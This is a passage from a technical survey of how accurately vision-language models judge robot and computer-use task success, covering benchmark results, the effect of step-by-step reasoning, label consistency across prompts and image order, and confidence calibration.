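The best detector was wrong about one time in four. Every specialist scored below all the general models except the smallest one. The detectors scored only about 1.3 points higher on average on the simulated sources than on the real ones, and their ranking was almost the same on both.

The source that contains only failures shows false positives directly. It consists of 30 kitchen episodes in which a real robot arm followed a script that ended in a mistake. Gemini 3 Flash, the detector with the best overall score, recognised 12 of the 30 as failures in the main comparison and 17 in another run with more deterministic settings, so it accepted around half of them as successes. Gemma-4-31B recognised 22. The sample is small, and all the episodes come from one kitchen set-up.

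Some of the variation between sources comes from how their creators defined failure. In PhAIL, the robot ran out of time in 61 of the 67 failures. BotFails, a collection of kitchen-style tasks, has labels for individual frames, and Navasardyan and colleagues counted an episode as failed if any frame was marked abnormal. An episode in which the robot made a mistake and then recovered could therefore count as a failure, and a detector that looked only at the end result would get it wrong.

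### Why contact is hard to judge

No detector scored above 0.60 in the main comparison on REASSEMBLE, a dataset in which human operators use a robot arm to assemble and take apart small parts on a standard test board, with actions such as aligning, twisting, pushing and pulling. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.61 in another run. The comparison used 124 short clips, which gives a margin of error of about plus or minus nine points, so the difference between 0.58 and 0.60 is well within it. The mean across all 13 detectors was 0.52, so most of them did little better than chance.

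Navasardyan and colleagues looked through many of the errors and noticed that the detectors mostly caught failures in which the robot handled the wrong object or one of the wrong colour. The detectors mostly missed failures in which the gripper closed on nothing, an object slipped out, or the robot let go in the wrong place. The researchers did not label the whole benchmark by type of failure, so this is an impression from a sample, without figures.

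A VLM should be better at recognizing that an object has moved than at judging contact. When an object moves across a table, a large patch of the image changes, and the change is still visible in the last frame. A VLM can compare the first and last frames and notice that the mug is now in the sink, without following anything in between. Contact leaves much less visible evidence. A fully inserted peg and one that stopped just short look almost the same from across the workspace, and the gripper often covers the point of contact. A brief slip can also fall between two sampled frames, which are about two seconds apart when 32 frames are spaced evenly over a one-minute clip.

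A single camera also gives little information about depth. In one FailBench sample, a robot was supposed to put grapes in a box, but its gripper never closed. From the first camera, the grapes appeared to be between the fingers. Two other cameras showed them lying on the table. Gemma-4-31B received all three views and still labeled the attempt a success, so missing evidence doesn't fully explain the error. The toy monkey case is similar because an object held just above a towel and one resting on it can look nearly identical from above.

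This explanation may be incomplete. The parts in the assembly clips are small, and detecting a mistake may require knowing how the particular board works. The staged errors in RoboFAC also include bad grasps and misplaced objects, yet the best general models scored 0.90 or more on them. Mistakes made on purpose may be easier to see. The images in some assembly clips may also not show whether a mistake occurred. Four of the 14 sources recorded force or sound, which might reveal whether a part clicked into place, but the detectors received only images. Testing people on the same clips would help to distinguish visible mistakes that the models miss from mistakes that the images don't show.

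### Comparing images and ordering frames

Preference labels need a different kind of test, because the VLM chooses between two images without scoring either. Chen and colleagues ran such a test to choose a labeller for VLM-AR3L, their system that combines rewards for states with rewards for progress. They used ten simulated tasks with 100 image pairs each. The second image was closer to the goal in half of the pairs, so chance is again 0.50.

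| Labeller | Mean over ten tasks | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | 0.82 | 0.70, moving a container of water | 0.91, balancing a pole on a cart |
| GPT-4.1 nano (April 2025) | 0.68 | 0.60, pushing a ball into a goal | 0.81, straightening a rope and sweeping a cube into a hole |
| Phi-3.5-Vision (2024) | 0.67 | 0.52, pushing a ball into a goal | 0.90, milking a cow and shearing a sheep in Minecraft |
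| Gemma 3 12B (2025) | 0.51 | 0.50, seven of the tasks | 0.54, shearing a sheep in Minecraft |

CLIP, the image-text similarity model, scored 0.07 on drawer opening, far worse than guessing. It nearly always picked the wrong answer, so a policy that maximised its similarity score might well learn to keep the drawer shut.

Two details make Gemini's results less impressive than they look for an older model. First, the figures in the table combine results from different prompts. With the short prompt that Chen and colleagues later used in training, Gemini scored 0.58 instead of 0.70 on the water task and 0.73 instead of 0.87 on the ball task. Second, the model could choose the first image, choose the second or say it was unsure, and the researchers counted "first" and "unsure" as the same answer. If the two images were equally good and the model preferred the first, its answer was marked correct,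 but it would be a false preference in a system that trains a reward model on these choices.

The images are also easier than most real ones. In the three robot-arm tasks, the gripper started near the object and the camera pointed straight at it. The accuracies therefore apply to clear views of simple scenes. They are not comparable with the FailBench scores, although both scales run from 0.50 for guessing to 1.00 for perfection, because a model can choose the better of two images without deciding whether either shows a finished task.

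OpenGVL, a public leaderboard from 2025, has a similar gap. It uses the frame-ordering test from Generative Value Learning. According to Lee and colleagues, it covers 14 VLMs and six tasks, and all the videos are successful expert demonstrations. A high score is evidence that a model can tell early stages of a task from later ones.

Putting the demonstrations in the right order doesn't show that the model can detect failure, because none of those videos contains a failure. A model that always scored the end of an attempt as 100% could order them all correctly and still give 100% to the video in which the gripper topples over beside the closed drawer.

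### Why the tests rank models differently

Gemini 3 Flash ranked first on FailBench and 12th on RoboRewardBench. RoboReward 8B ranked first on RoboRewardBench and 7th on FailBench, where its balanced accuracy was 0.62. Only these two models appear in both tests in the same version, so the benchmarks may disagree less than this comparison suggests. The disagreement still has at least two likely causes.

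A labeller can be inaccurate on graded scores but still accurate on binary success labels, or the reverse. Take four rollouts with true scores of 5, 3, 2 and 2, where only the 5 is a success. A strict labeller gives them 5, 1, 1 and 1. Its mean absolute error (MAE) is 1.0, which would put it in the lower half of RoboRewardBench, but it separates the success from the failures perfectly. A cautious labeller gives 4, 3, 2 and 2. Its MAE is only 0.25, but if only a 5 counts as success, it misses the one success and its balanced accuracy is 0.50.

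FailBench contains some evidence that this happens in practice. One of its 14 sources is a sample of 100 clips from RoboRewardBench itself, in which clips with a score of 5 count as successes and those with a 2 or a 3 count as failures. Navasardyan and colleagues left out the 4s as too ambiguous. On these clips, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest balanced accuracy of the 13 detectors, 0.86, and RoboReward 8B got 0.71. On the full graded test, RoboReward 8B did better than Gemini 3 Flash. Removing these near misses probably helped Gemini, and RoboReward's result also depends on where someone draws the line between success and failure, because it normally gives scores from 1 to 5.

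The other likely cause is how the failures were created. When researchers change the instruction of a successful demonstration, the robot in the video still moves competently and finishes its original task. The labeller has to notice that this task doesn't match the new instruction, mainly by matching words to objects. When researchers cut a video short, the robot hasn't finished the task. Neither method produces videos of a robot dropping an object or closing its gripper on air, as a half-trained policy often does.

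The scores only partly fit this explanation. On RoboRewardBench, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Pro had larger errors on RoboArena's natural failures than on the altered demonstrations. On FailBench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.72 on clips from RoboArena and 0.86 on those from RoboRewardBench. But Qwen3-VL Instruct 8B did slightly better on RoboArena than elsewhere, and across all 13 detectors, the FailBench source with edited failures was no easier than many of the sources with natural failures. How a failure looks probably matters more than whether someone arranged it.

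For reinforcement learning, MAE on natural rollouts is the more relevant measure if the policy gets a graded score, and balanced accuracy is more relevant if it gets a single reward for success. In Lee and colleagues' simulated experiments, a lower MAE was associated with better policies. Because scores differ so much between datasets, a researcher would learn more from testing the model on a few hundred rollouts of their own robot than from either average.

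### Newer models and agents on screens

Neither robot test includes a general proprietary model released in 2026, so both probably understate what the best current VLMs can do. It is hard to guess by how much, because the later GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had larger errors than GPT-5 on RoboRewardBench. More recent results exist for a related problem, judging agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. Developers use VLM judges for these agents to produce rewards and select training data. Each rollout consists of screenshots and a written record of the agent's actions and often its thoughts.

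Early results were poor. AgentRewardBench (2025) contains 1,302 rollouts with expert labels, and no judge exceeded 70% precision, so at least 30% of the runs each judge accepted had failed. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, tested several judges on two sets of web tasks. One judge from 2024, which used GPT-4o, accepted 45% and 60% of the failed runs. Their own system, which uses GPT-5.2 and finds the screenshots relevant to each requirement, accepted only 1% and 8%, but it rejected almost a third of the successful runs. Other teams report better figures on their own tasks. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 87 of 100 rollouts. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), people confirmed 475 of 480 accepted runs as full successes and found that 25 of 480 rejected runs had succeeded. The reference labels can also be wrong. Rosset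 and colleagues rechecked 30 runs that AgentRewardBench lists as successes and considered 8 of them failures. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the opposite error in another benchmark, whose automatic scripts rejected 34 runs that two annotators both judged successful. A second VLM cannot easily settle such cases. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet disagreed about the verdict or the type of error on 74 of 150 rollouts.

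*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the broadest current comparison, tested 27 VLMs as judges on 1,019 rollouts with human labels. Newer models did better, with accuracy rising from 81.0% for GPT-4o to 87.4% for GPT-5 and 89.5% for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest accuracy, at 89.7%, but fell to 69.7% on 284 hard cases, mostly ones on which the human annotators had at first disagreed. Answering "failure" every time would have been equally accurate on these cases but would have recognised none of the successes, whereas Claude recognised about 70% of them. Across all the judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one. The judges also relied heavily on the written record. Removing it lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on average, while changing which screenshots they received made a difference of less than half a point. They had more trouble catching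 failures that depended on reading the screen than mistakes in planning, which the text often revealed. Robot videos normally come without such text, so accuracy near 90% on screen-based tasks does not imply similar accuracy on robot tasks.

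## Whether step-by-step reasoning improves the labels

People who credit "reasoning" for a VLM's accurate labels can mean three things. They may mean general capability, which usually comes with a larger or newer model, explicit reasoning written out before the verdict, or a skill learned from robot videos, estimating how far a physical task has progressed. Both large and small models can answer with or without written reasoning. Published comparisons often change two of these three factors at once, so a better score doesn't always show which one helped.

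### Judges that read text

The best evidence for explicit reasoning comes from text-only judges. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen 3 language models on RewardBench, where a judge reads a request and two responses and picks the better one. They ran each model with the same prompt, with and without written reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning raised the average accuracy of the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters, from about 79% to 90%. Putting seven solved examples in the prompt instead gave less than half the gain and needed more than four times as much computation.

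Most of the gain came from reasoning problems and difficult chat comparisons, where accuracy rose by 19 points each, compared with 1 point on ordinary chat and 4 on safety. On safety, a detailed rubric without reasoning did better (95% against 88%). With or without reasoning, the smallest model scored below the 50% expected from random guessing on difficult chat and safety.

Step-by-step reasoning seems to help when the labelling task requires working something out and the judge model is capable enough to do it. It also matters that everything the judge needs is in the prompt. The judge can check a line of a calculation by redoing it, but if it misjudged whether the gripper reached the drawer handle, it has to go back to the video, because rereading its own reasoning won't help.

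### Judges that also see an image

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that do receive an image, along with a question about it and two AI-written answers. Each judge had to choose the better answer on a single criterion, such as whether it avoided describing things that were not there. Human annotators supplied the 1,425 reference choices. Some answers were open-ended, such as captions, and others were worked solutions to maths problems and puzzles. The table gives the percentage of correct choices without and with thinking. Guessing would give about 50%. "8B" means 8 billion parameters.

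| Judge | Open-ended answers | Worked solutions |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 59.1 → 61.0 | 62.0 → 65.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.2 → 60.6 | 56.9 → 70.7 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.4 → 65.1 | 71.4 → 69.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.5 → 64.9 | 71.4 → 73.9 |

The small judges improved with thinking, while the large ones improved little or got slightly worse. Xiong and colleagues suggest that larger models can already apply the criteria without writing out their reasoning. The InternVL rows are the cleaner comparison because a setting turns thinking on and off in the same model. Qwen publishes its thinking and non-thinking versions as separately trained models, so its gain of almost 14 points may come as much from the extra training as from the written reasoning.

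Step-by-step reasoning again helped more with worked solutions than with open-ended answers. The proprietary models fit this pattern too. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, and GPT-4o, which does not, were tied on open-ended answers at just under 70%. On worked solutions, o4-mini led by 81% to 70%. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Training a model to reason about one subject did not make it a better judge in general. Xiong and colleagues also tried three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with extra reasoning training on material such as maths and charts. All three had become better at reasoning, but as judges they were less likely to notice when one answer was better on one criterion and worse on another.

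### What a larger model adds

For the InternVL judges, model size mattered more than step-by-step reasoning. Without such reasoning, the 38B model beat the 8B model by 6 points on open-ended answers and 9 on worked solutions.

Larger models also do better on robot videos, but only for some judgements. Navasardyan and colleagues ran three sizes of Qwen3-VL-Thinking on FailBench, their test of success verdicts. Overall balanced accuracy rose from 0.53 for the 2B model to 0.65 for the 4B and 0.69 for the 8B. On staged errors, it rose from 0.50 to 0.83 to 0.90. On contact-rich assembly, where the verdict depends on whether two parts are touching, all three models scored at chance (0.51, 0.53 and 0.49). Larger models are not reliably better at graded scores either, since GPT-5 mini had a lower error than GPT-5 on RoboRewardBench.

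One likely reason is that developers mostly enlarge the language part of a VLM and reuse a nearly identical vision encoder, the component that turns pixels into something the language part can use (Anvekar, Bardoliya and colleagues, 2025, *The Perceptual Observatory Characterizing Robustness and Grounding in MLLMs*). In one of the paper's tests, a model sees a celebrity's face and has to find the same person among four pictures. When the matching picture was the unaltered photo, Qwen2.5-VL improved from 34% at 3B to 78% at 7B. When an image generator had redrawn the matching picture in another style, accuracy fell from 23% at 3B to 10% at 7B, well below the 25% expected from guessing, and the 72B model scored only 32%. Another family, Gemma 3, did improve with size on the redrawn faces, from 26% to 43%, so the pattern doesn't hold for every model family. Matching faces is also very different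 from judging a grasp. Still, a VLM with a larger language part can be much better on clean pictures without being better on unfamiliar ones, and a laboratory's camera view may well be unfamiliar.

The same researchers found that thinking improved performance on clean or slightly noisy images. But on the redrawn faces, it made models worse at carrying over the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth from the original photo.

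### When longer reasoning costs accuracy

In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) tracked visual accuracy during reasoning by interrupting three reasoning VLMs at commas, full stops and line breaks and asking for an immediate answer. Early reasoning improved accuracy, but later reasoning added little. On two tests that depend heavily on visual detail, accuracy ended more than two points below its peak, which almost cancelled the benefit of reasoning.

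GPT-5 sorted the wrong answers of one model, Vision-R1, by cause. About 55% were errors of perception, such as misreading a chart, 33% were errors of logic, and the rest were errors of knowledge. In roughly a third or more of the perception errors, the model would have been right if it had stopped earlier. This share probably overstates how often the model knew the answer and then reasoned its way to a wrong one, because a correct answer at any stopping point counted. A model that wavers between two options will be right at some point by luck.

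Tian and colleagues call the cause visual forgetting. In one example they traced, the share of the model's attention that went to the image fell to almost nothing as the text grew. This alone does not prove much, because some decline is unavoidable when each new word competes with the image for attention. They found better evidence by showing the image again at four points during the reasoning, which raised average accuracy by about 1.5 points over ordinary reasoning. The effect is real but small, and it leaves most of the perception errors unexplained.

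Tests from October 2026 on newer models suggest that thinking helps with some visual questions and hurts with others. Researchers showed 12 open-weight VLMs 3D objects made of 10 to 15 coloured cubes, each from two opposite sides. Thinking raised accuracy by about 14 points when the models had to count the distinct colours or decide whether the object would fit in a container, but lowered it when they had to count the cubes. With two of the larger models, average accuracy at counting cubes fell from 37% without thinking to 20% with the largest thinking budget, and accuracy at spotting a false flat projection of the object fell from 52% to 46%. The thinking runs also used longer prompts that broke each task into steps, so the main comparison did not isolate the effect of the thinking text.

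The difference between the tasks makes sense, because a model can list colours in words and tick them off, but to count cubes it has to combine two views into one solid shape, which is hard to do by describing how they might line up. Robot tasks probably divide in a similar way. If an instruction has several requirements (put the mug in the sink and close the cupboard), a written checklist may stop the model from forgetting one. If success depends only on whether a peg went in another few millimetres, the model has no separate requirements to list.

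### What robot judges write before a wrong verdict

Navasardyan and colleagues looked at the reasoning of Gemma-4-31B, the most accurate open-weight model in FailBench. The model wrote an average of 1,868 characters before wrong verdicts and 1,464 before correct ones.

The extra reasoning did not necessarily cause the errors, because hard cases may attract longer reasoning, just as a person hesitates longer over a blurry photo and is still more likely to get it wrong. The lengths are evidence against the idea that the model spent too little effort on the hard cases. Testing the effect of more or less effort would take a separate experiment that varied it on the same videos. The researchers' claim that more reasoning effort does not reduce the bias towards success rests on this comparison of lengths, so it is weaker than it sounds.

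Navasardyan and colleagues read a sample of errors and found that the model's reasoning often included the relevant detail and expressed doubt, but the model still answered "success". In one video, a robot left a toy at the mouth of a drawer. The reasoning included the question of whether the toy was in the drawer or just at it, but the model gave a verdict of success without resolving this. After a failed attempt at stacking, the reasoning ends with "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." The model treats success as the default unless there is proof of failure.

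In other cases, the reasoning describes events that did not happen. A robot dropped an apple while carrying it to a bowl, and the bowl was empty in every later frame. Yet the verification step in the model's output described the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. The model also counted a bolt as inserted when the robot had only carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. It accepted attempts that could not have worked, such as one in which the bowl was upside down throughout.

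These examples come from one model, and the researchers read only a small share of the errors, without a fixed protocol. They say that nothing in this part is statistically supported. A reader who looks for doubts in the reasoning before a "success" verdict will find some, but the reasoning behind correct verdicts might contain just as many. The bias toward "success" isn't universal either. RoboFAC-7B, one of the specialist models, correctly labeled all 30 failures in its home dataset, but it also labeled 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

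FailBench also contains scores for a thinking and a non-thinking version of the same 8B model. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking has a balanced accuracy of 0.69 and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct has 0.675, but the two scores come from different parts of the study. The researchers ran the Thinking version in the main comparison, with its recommended settings. They ran the Instruct version as a baseline for two specialists derived from it, using matched prompts and settings for those comparisons. They do not say whether the Thinking and Instruct runs shared a prompt. Scores can differ by as much between runs of a single model with different settings: Gemma-4-31B scored 0.75 in the main comparison and 0.768 in another run with more deterministic settings. The Thinking version was ahead on nine of the 13 sources and behind on four, including contact-rich assembly (0.49 against 0.55). These results are consistent with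 reasoning having a modest benefit or none.

### Switching reasoning on and off

Two experiments already mentioned changed only the written reasoning on a reward task, with different results. The reasoning made almost no difference to the success verdicts that Ma and colleagues collected, but when Wang and colleagues removed it from their image comparisons, policies did worse on most tasks. The text in those comparisons was mostly description, so it may have helped by making the model examine the images carefully.

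Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ProgressLM*, ran the broadest test of this kind. A model received a demonstration of a robot task, with a percentage of progress beside each step, and a single image from somewhere in the middle of an attempt. It had to estimate the progress in that image. In one condition, it answered directly. In the other, the prompt made it find the most similar step in the demonstration, explain the choice, compare the image with that step and only then give a percentage. The benchmark has 3,325 images from 240 recorded attempts. These are some of the results without and with the reasoning prompt:

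| Model | Error in the score (lower is better) | Order of the scores (100 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.9 → 18.9 | 82.5 → 83.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20.8 → 21.5 | 81.1 → 81.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 21.2 → 22.3 | 74.8 → 82.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25.9 → 28.1 | 60.3 → 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 29.4 → 24.9 | 56.2 → 72.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.0 → 44.2 | 31.0 → 40.6 |

Of the 13 general models, six had a smaller error with reasoning and seven had a larger one. The order of the scores improved more often, in nine of the 12 models for which it can be compared. Reasoning therefore helped models tell early stages from late ones more reliably than it helped them give the right number. This is useful when the reward is based on changes in progress, which requires the right order, but a system that ends an attempt and gives the reward when the score reaches 95 needs the right number.

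The results for GPT-5 may understate the effect of reasoning, because GPT-5 can reason internally before a "direct" answer. Some other changes are also hard to interpret. InternVL3.5-38B's error rose the most, from 33 to 51, but it declined to score 38% of the answerable images when it answered directly and only 4% when it reasoned. With reasoning, it probably attempted many hard images that it had skipped when answering directly.

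The effect of the reasoning prompt depended on the camera angle. When the image and the demonstration came from the same camera, the prompt raised the error of ten of the 13 models. When they came from different cameras, it lowered Qwen2.5-VL-72B's error by 5 points and Qwen2.5-VL-32B's by 13, although it had raised both models' error with the same camera. With the same camera, a model can match the image to the most similar picture in the demonstration, and describing it in words may only lose detail. Pictures from different cameras don't line up, so the model has to work out which step they have in common. Smaller models mostly got worse either way. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these models follow the format of the reasoning without understanding the progress any better.

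### Training a model to reason about progress

Models that learn to reason specifically about robot tasks show much larger gains. *From Passive Observer to Active Critic* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRIMO R1, which is built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model receives the instruction, an image from before the attempt, a video of the attempt and an image of the current state. It writes out its reasoning, then scores progress from 0 to 100.

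Training had two stages. The model first imitated about 116,000 examples with written reasoning. It then went through reinforcement learning on 182,000 more, with a reward for the right format and another for accuracy:

r_acc = max(0, 1 − |ŷ − y| / 100)

Here ŷ is the model's score and y is the true one. Suppose the true progress is 60 and the model writes two answers for the same video, ending in scores of 50 and 90. The answers receive rewards of 0.9 and 0.7. Because the first answer's reward is above the average of the two, training makes its text more likely, including its reasoning.

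The comparison separates the three meanings of reasoning quite well. The table gives mean absolute error on the 100-point scale. The average covers four environments, all of which appeared in PRIMO R1's training except the real humanoid robot.

| Model | Average error | Humanoid robot |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the starting point | 30.0 | 34.7 |
| Video-R1 7B, with training to reason about general videos | 29.5 | 31.9 |
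| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model ten times as large | 23.8 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 24.0 | 32.6 |
| GPT-4o | 20.7 | 25.4 |
| PRIMO R1 7B | 15.5 | 21.4 |

General reasoning training made almost no difference to the error, a tenfold increase in model size reduced it by about 6 points, and training on robot progress reduced it by more than 14. Training on robot progress also helped on the unfamiliar humanoid. If every level of progress were equally common, a labeller that always answered 50 would have an average error of 25. By that rough standard, several of the general models were barely using the video.

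This is good evidence that specialised training helps, but weaker evidence that the reasoning does. PRIMO R1 was trained on many robot videos with correct scores, and a model trained on the same videos to output only a number might also have improved a lot. The accuracy reward also depends only on the final number. If the model describes a grasp that never happened but gives the right percentage, training reinforces the false description along with the score. On RoboFail, a test of failure detection for which it had no specific training, PRIMO R1 was right 67% of the time. That is 6 percentage points more than OpenAI's o1, but being wrong one time in three still makes it a poor source of success verdicts.

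Zhang and colleagues had similar success training a 3B model to find the nearest point in the demonstration and then compare the image with it. The model's error fell from 35.0 to 15.3, lower than GPT-5's. But when Liu and colleagues tested the model on their own data, its average error was 20.9 with its usual inputs and 32.6 with the inputs they gave the general models. The model seems to have learned to compare an image with a demonstration, which helps only when there is a demonstration.

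A model can also learn reasoning that works only on familiar videos. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) used a 38B model to write short training explanations of robot successes and failures, about 118 tokens each. For actions, the explanation describes the images before and after, then judges whether the step was complete. The 38B model received the object positions and the reason for the failure, so it could write a sensible explanation without spotting the failure itself. The model trained on these explanations gets neither when it judges a new video. In FailBench, the thinking version of Guardian scored 0.63, the same as the model it started from. It scored much higher than that model on the two sources that come from Guardian's own creators (0.85 against 0.56 on one of them), but lower on average across the other eleven (0.60 against 0.64).

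*Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ARMOR, a model that works in several rounds and can use its previous verdict and explanation to revise both. One output layer gives the verdict and another writes the explanation, so the final verdict is not simply the last line of the reasoning. The two can therefore be measured separately, which is useful because a convincing explanation does not guarantee a correct label. The evaluation puts the models compared with ARMOR at some disadvantage. They must give their verdict in a prescribed format, and an answer in the wrong format counts as an error even if the judgement was right.

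### Seeing or inferring

Most of the evidence suggests that the models make more mistakes in seeing than in reasoning. Tian and colleagues found more perception errors than logic errors. In the tests with coloured cubes, researchers annotated 44 lines of reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. In 42 of them, the model misread the image, and it often carried the mistake through to the end. The lost apple in FailBench is the same kind of error.

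"Seeing" itself involves two steps, though. The detail in the image has to reach the language part of the model intact, and the language part has to use it. For the coloured cubes, the failure was partly in the second step. Researchers trained a small separate network on the image information that one VLM passes to its language part. This network recovered the exact number of cubes of every colour for 65% of objects, compared with 3% for the VLM itself.

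The same may be true of some robot videos. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash mark the part of the scene needed to judge the outcome, then judge a version of the video cropped to that area. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. With Gemma-4-31B as the judge, blacking out the rest of the picture worked almost as well as cropping, and enlarging the cropped area worked less well. Apparently the judges already had useful detail but gave it too little weight. Gemini's score on contact-rich assembly rose only from 0.57 to 0.59, so the detail may be missing from those clips.

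Inference fails in a narrower way. In the toy example, the model's reasoning raised the question of whether the toy was in the drawer, but then assumed success. Longer reasoning could help there if the model had to resolve that question before answering. It can't help with the closed drawer from the *RoboReward* tests if the model actually misread the video as showing the successful pull it later described, because 5 is the correct score for a successful pull.

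## Whether the labels are consistent and the confidence calibrated

The accuracy tests mostly used one wording of the instruction and one arrangement of the images for each attempt. Anyone who builds a reward system also has to choose both, often arbitrarily. If the label changes with those choices, part of the reward reflects the prompt instead of the robot's behaviour.

### The same attempt in other words

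"Open the drawer" and "pull the drawer until it is open" mean the same thing, so an attempt should get the same reward under either instruction. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this on 2,390 recorded real-robot attempts whose true progress was known. They wrote and checked 21,673 paraphrases of the instructions, about nine per attempt. Some changed individual words, some rearranged the sentence, and some reworded the action or the goal.

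Changing only the wording could substantially shift a progress score or even change a label from failure to success. The problem was widespread among both proprietary and open models and grew as the paraphrase moved further from the original. Neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably reduced it, but reward models trained on robot attempts were much more stable.

How much harm this does depends on the training set-up. If a robot practises one task under one fixed instruction, a wording that adds half a point to every score does little damage. The wording matters more if it changes which attempt scores higher or moves failures past the threshold for success. The risk is greater when a policy learns from many people's instructions, because two identical attempts can earn different rewards if two people phrased the request differently. The algorithm will then attribute the difference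 to the robot's actions.

### Frame order, noise and layout

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, tested other changes that should not matter. Their benchmark, GridWM-Judge, uses small simulated worlds made of square tiles, where an agent fetches keys, opens doors and crosses rooms. The simulator records exactly what happened, so there is no doubt about the correct verdict. Ten VLMs judged the same runs before and after each change, with 1,080 comparisons per change:

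| Change | Verdicts that went from right to wrong | Verdicts that went from wrong to right | Total changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames in reverse order | 136 | 92 | 21.1% |
| Image noise | 59 | 75 | 12.4% |
| Different colour, contrast, brightness or sharpness | 46 | 55 | 9.4% |

The changes in the two directions largely cancel, so average accuracy moved by at most four percentage points. A test that reported only the average would have missed most of the instability. The evidence about any particular model is weaker, because none of the researchers' 180 comparisons was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Some of the changed verdicts may also be ordinary variation between runs, since not every model can run deterministically.

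Layout seemed to matter more. When the researchers supplied the same frames both as one storyboard and as separate images, the two verdicts differed in 36% of comparisons for successful runs and 26% for failed ones. GPT-4o accepted 28% of the successful runs when shown storyboards and 78% when shown separate images, though there were only 18 such runs. The prompt wording and test date also differed between the two formats, so layout may not be the whole cause.

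GPT-5.4 accepted 6% of the successful runs in either format, so its labels were consistent but nearly useless as rewards. To detect judges that are consistent but inaccurate, Zhang and colleagues paired each successful run with a failed one in which the agent took the same actions but the world was slightly different, for example with the goal in another place. The judge also saw a successful example for reference. Across 432 pairs, GPT-5.4 judged both runs correctly 32% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. In a smaller version of the test, Claude rejected 92% of the failed runs but also 75% of the successful ones.

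An earlier version of the study, *GridWM-Judge*, covered 13 VLMs and found that models better at predicting the effect of a single action did not always give more stable verdicts. Their verdicts were sometimes less stable, because the weaker models mostly repeated a default answer.

Asking for a rationale did not reliably help here either. It raised GPT-5.4's share of correct pairs by 3 points, well within the margin of error, and Claude's share was 17 points lower than with a similar prompt that asked only for a verdict. Replacing the images with a text description of the simulator's state helped much more, raising GPT-5.4's share from 47% to 77% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 93%. This fits the earlier evidence that the models make more mistakes in seeing than in reasoning, although the text also made the goal easier to work out.

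### Which image comes first

The order of two images should not affect which one a labeller prefers. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, took 100 images from expert attempts at each of seven simulated tasks and had a VLM compare pairs of them in both orders, for 10,000 comparisons per task. An unbiased labeller would choose the second image about half the time.

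Ovis2, an open model with 16 billion parameters, chose the second image in 81% to 94% of comparisons on four tasks from Meta-World, a common set of robot-arm simulations. Its accuracy was between 0.48 and 0.59, while a labeller that always chose the second image would have scored 0.495.

The counts also limit how often Ovis2 could have preferred the same image in both orders. One hundred images form 4,950 pairs, and to be consistent on a pair, the model has to answer "first" once and "second" once. On the window-opening task it answered "first" only 639 times, so it was consistent on at most 639 pairs, or 13%, and its choice on the rest depended on the order.

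Qwen3-VL, with 8 billion parameters, was far more balanced on three simulated kitchen tasks, with accuracy between 0.60 and 0.75. The model, tasks and prompt all differed, so it isn't clear which removed the bias.

If the system picks the order at random, this bias mostly wastes queries. The reward model learns little from contradictory labels for similar pairs, which pull its scores together. A fixed order would be worse, because a system that always put the later frame second would teach its reward model that later frames are better, whatever the robot was doing. Müller and Kudenko limit the damage by using the labels only for potential-based shaping, where wrong labels can slow learning but don't change the best policy.

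### What calibration measures

An inconsistent labeller would be less of a problem if it also gave a useful warning when it was unsure. A system could then discard doubtful labels, or use the probability of success as the reward instead of a plain yes or no. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, study the confidence of robot policies in their own actions, but the definition they use applies to labellers too:

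P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c

Here C is the probability of success that the labeller reports, and Y is 1 if the attempt really succeeded and 0 if it failed. Of the attempts given a probability of 0.8, 80% should be successes.

The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the attempts into bins by reported probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average probability and the actual share of successes, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

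ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | share of successes in bin b − average probability in bin b |

N is the number of attempts and n_b the number in bin b. This is how it works for an invented labeller and 100 attempts:

| Reported probability | Attempts | Real successes | Share of successes | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 50 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
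| 0.95 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.075 |

The total is 0.165, so on average the reported probability is off by about 17 percentage points.

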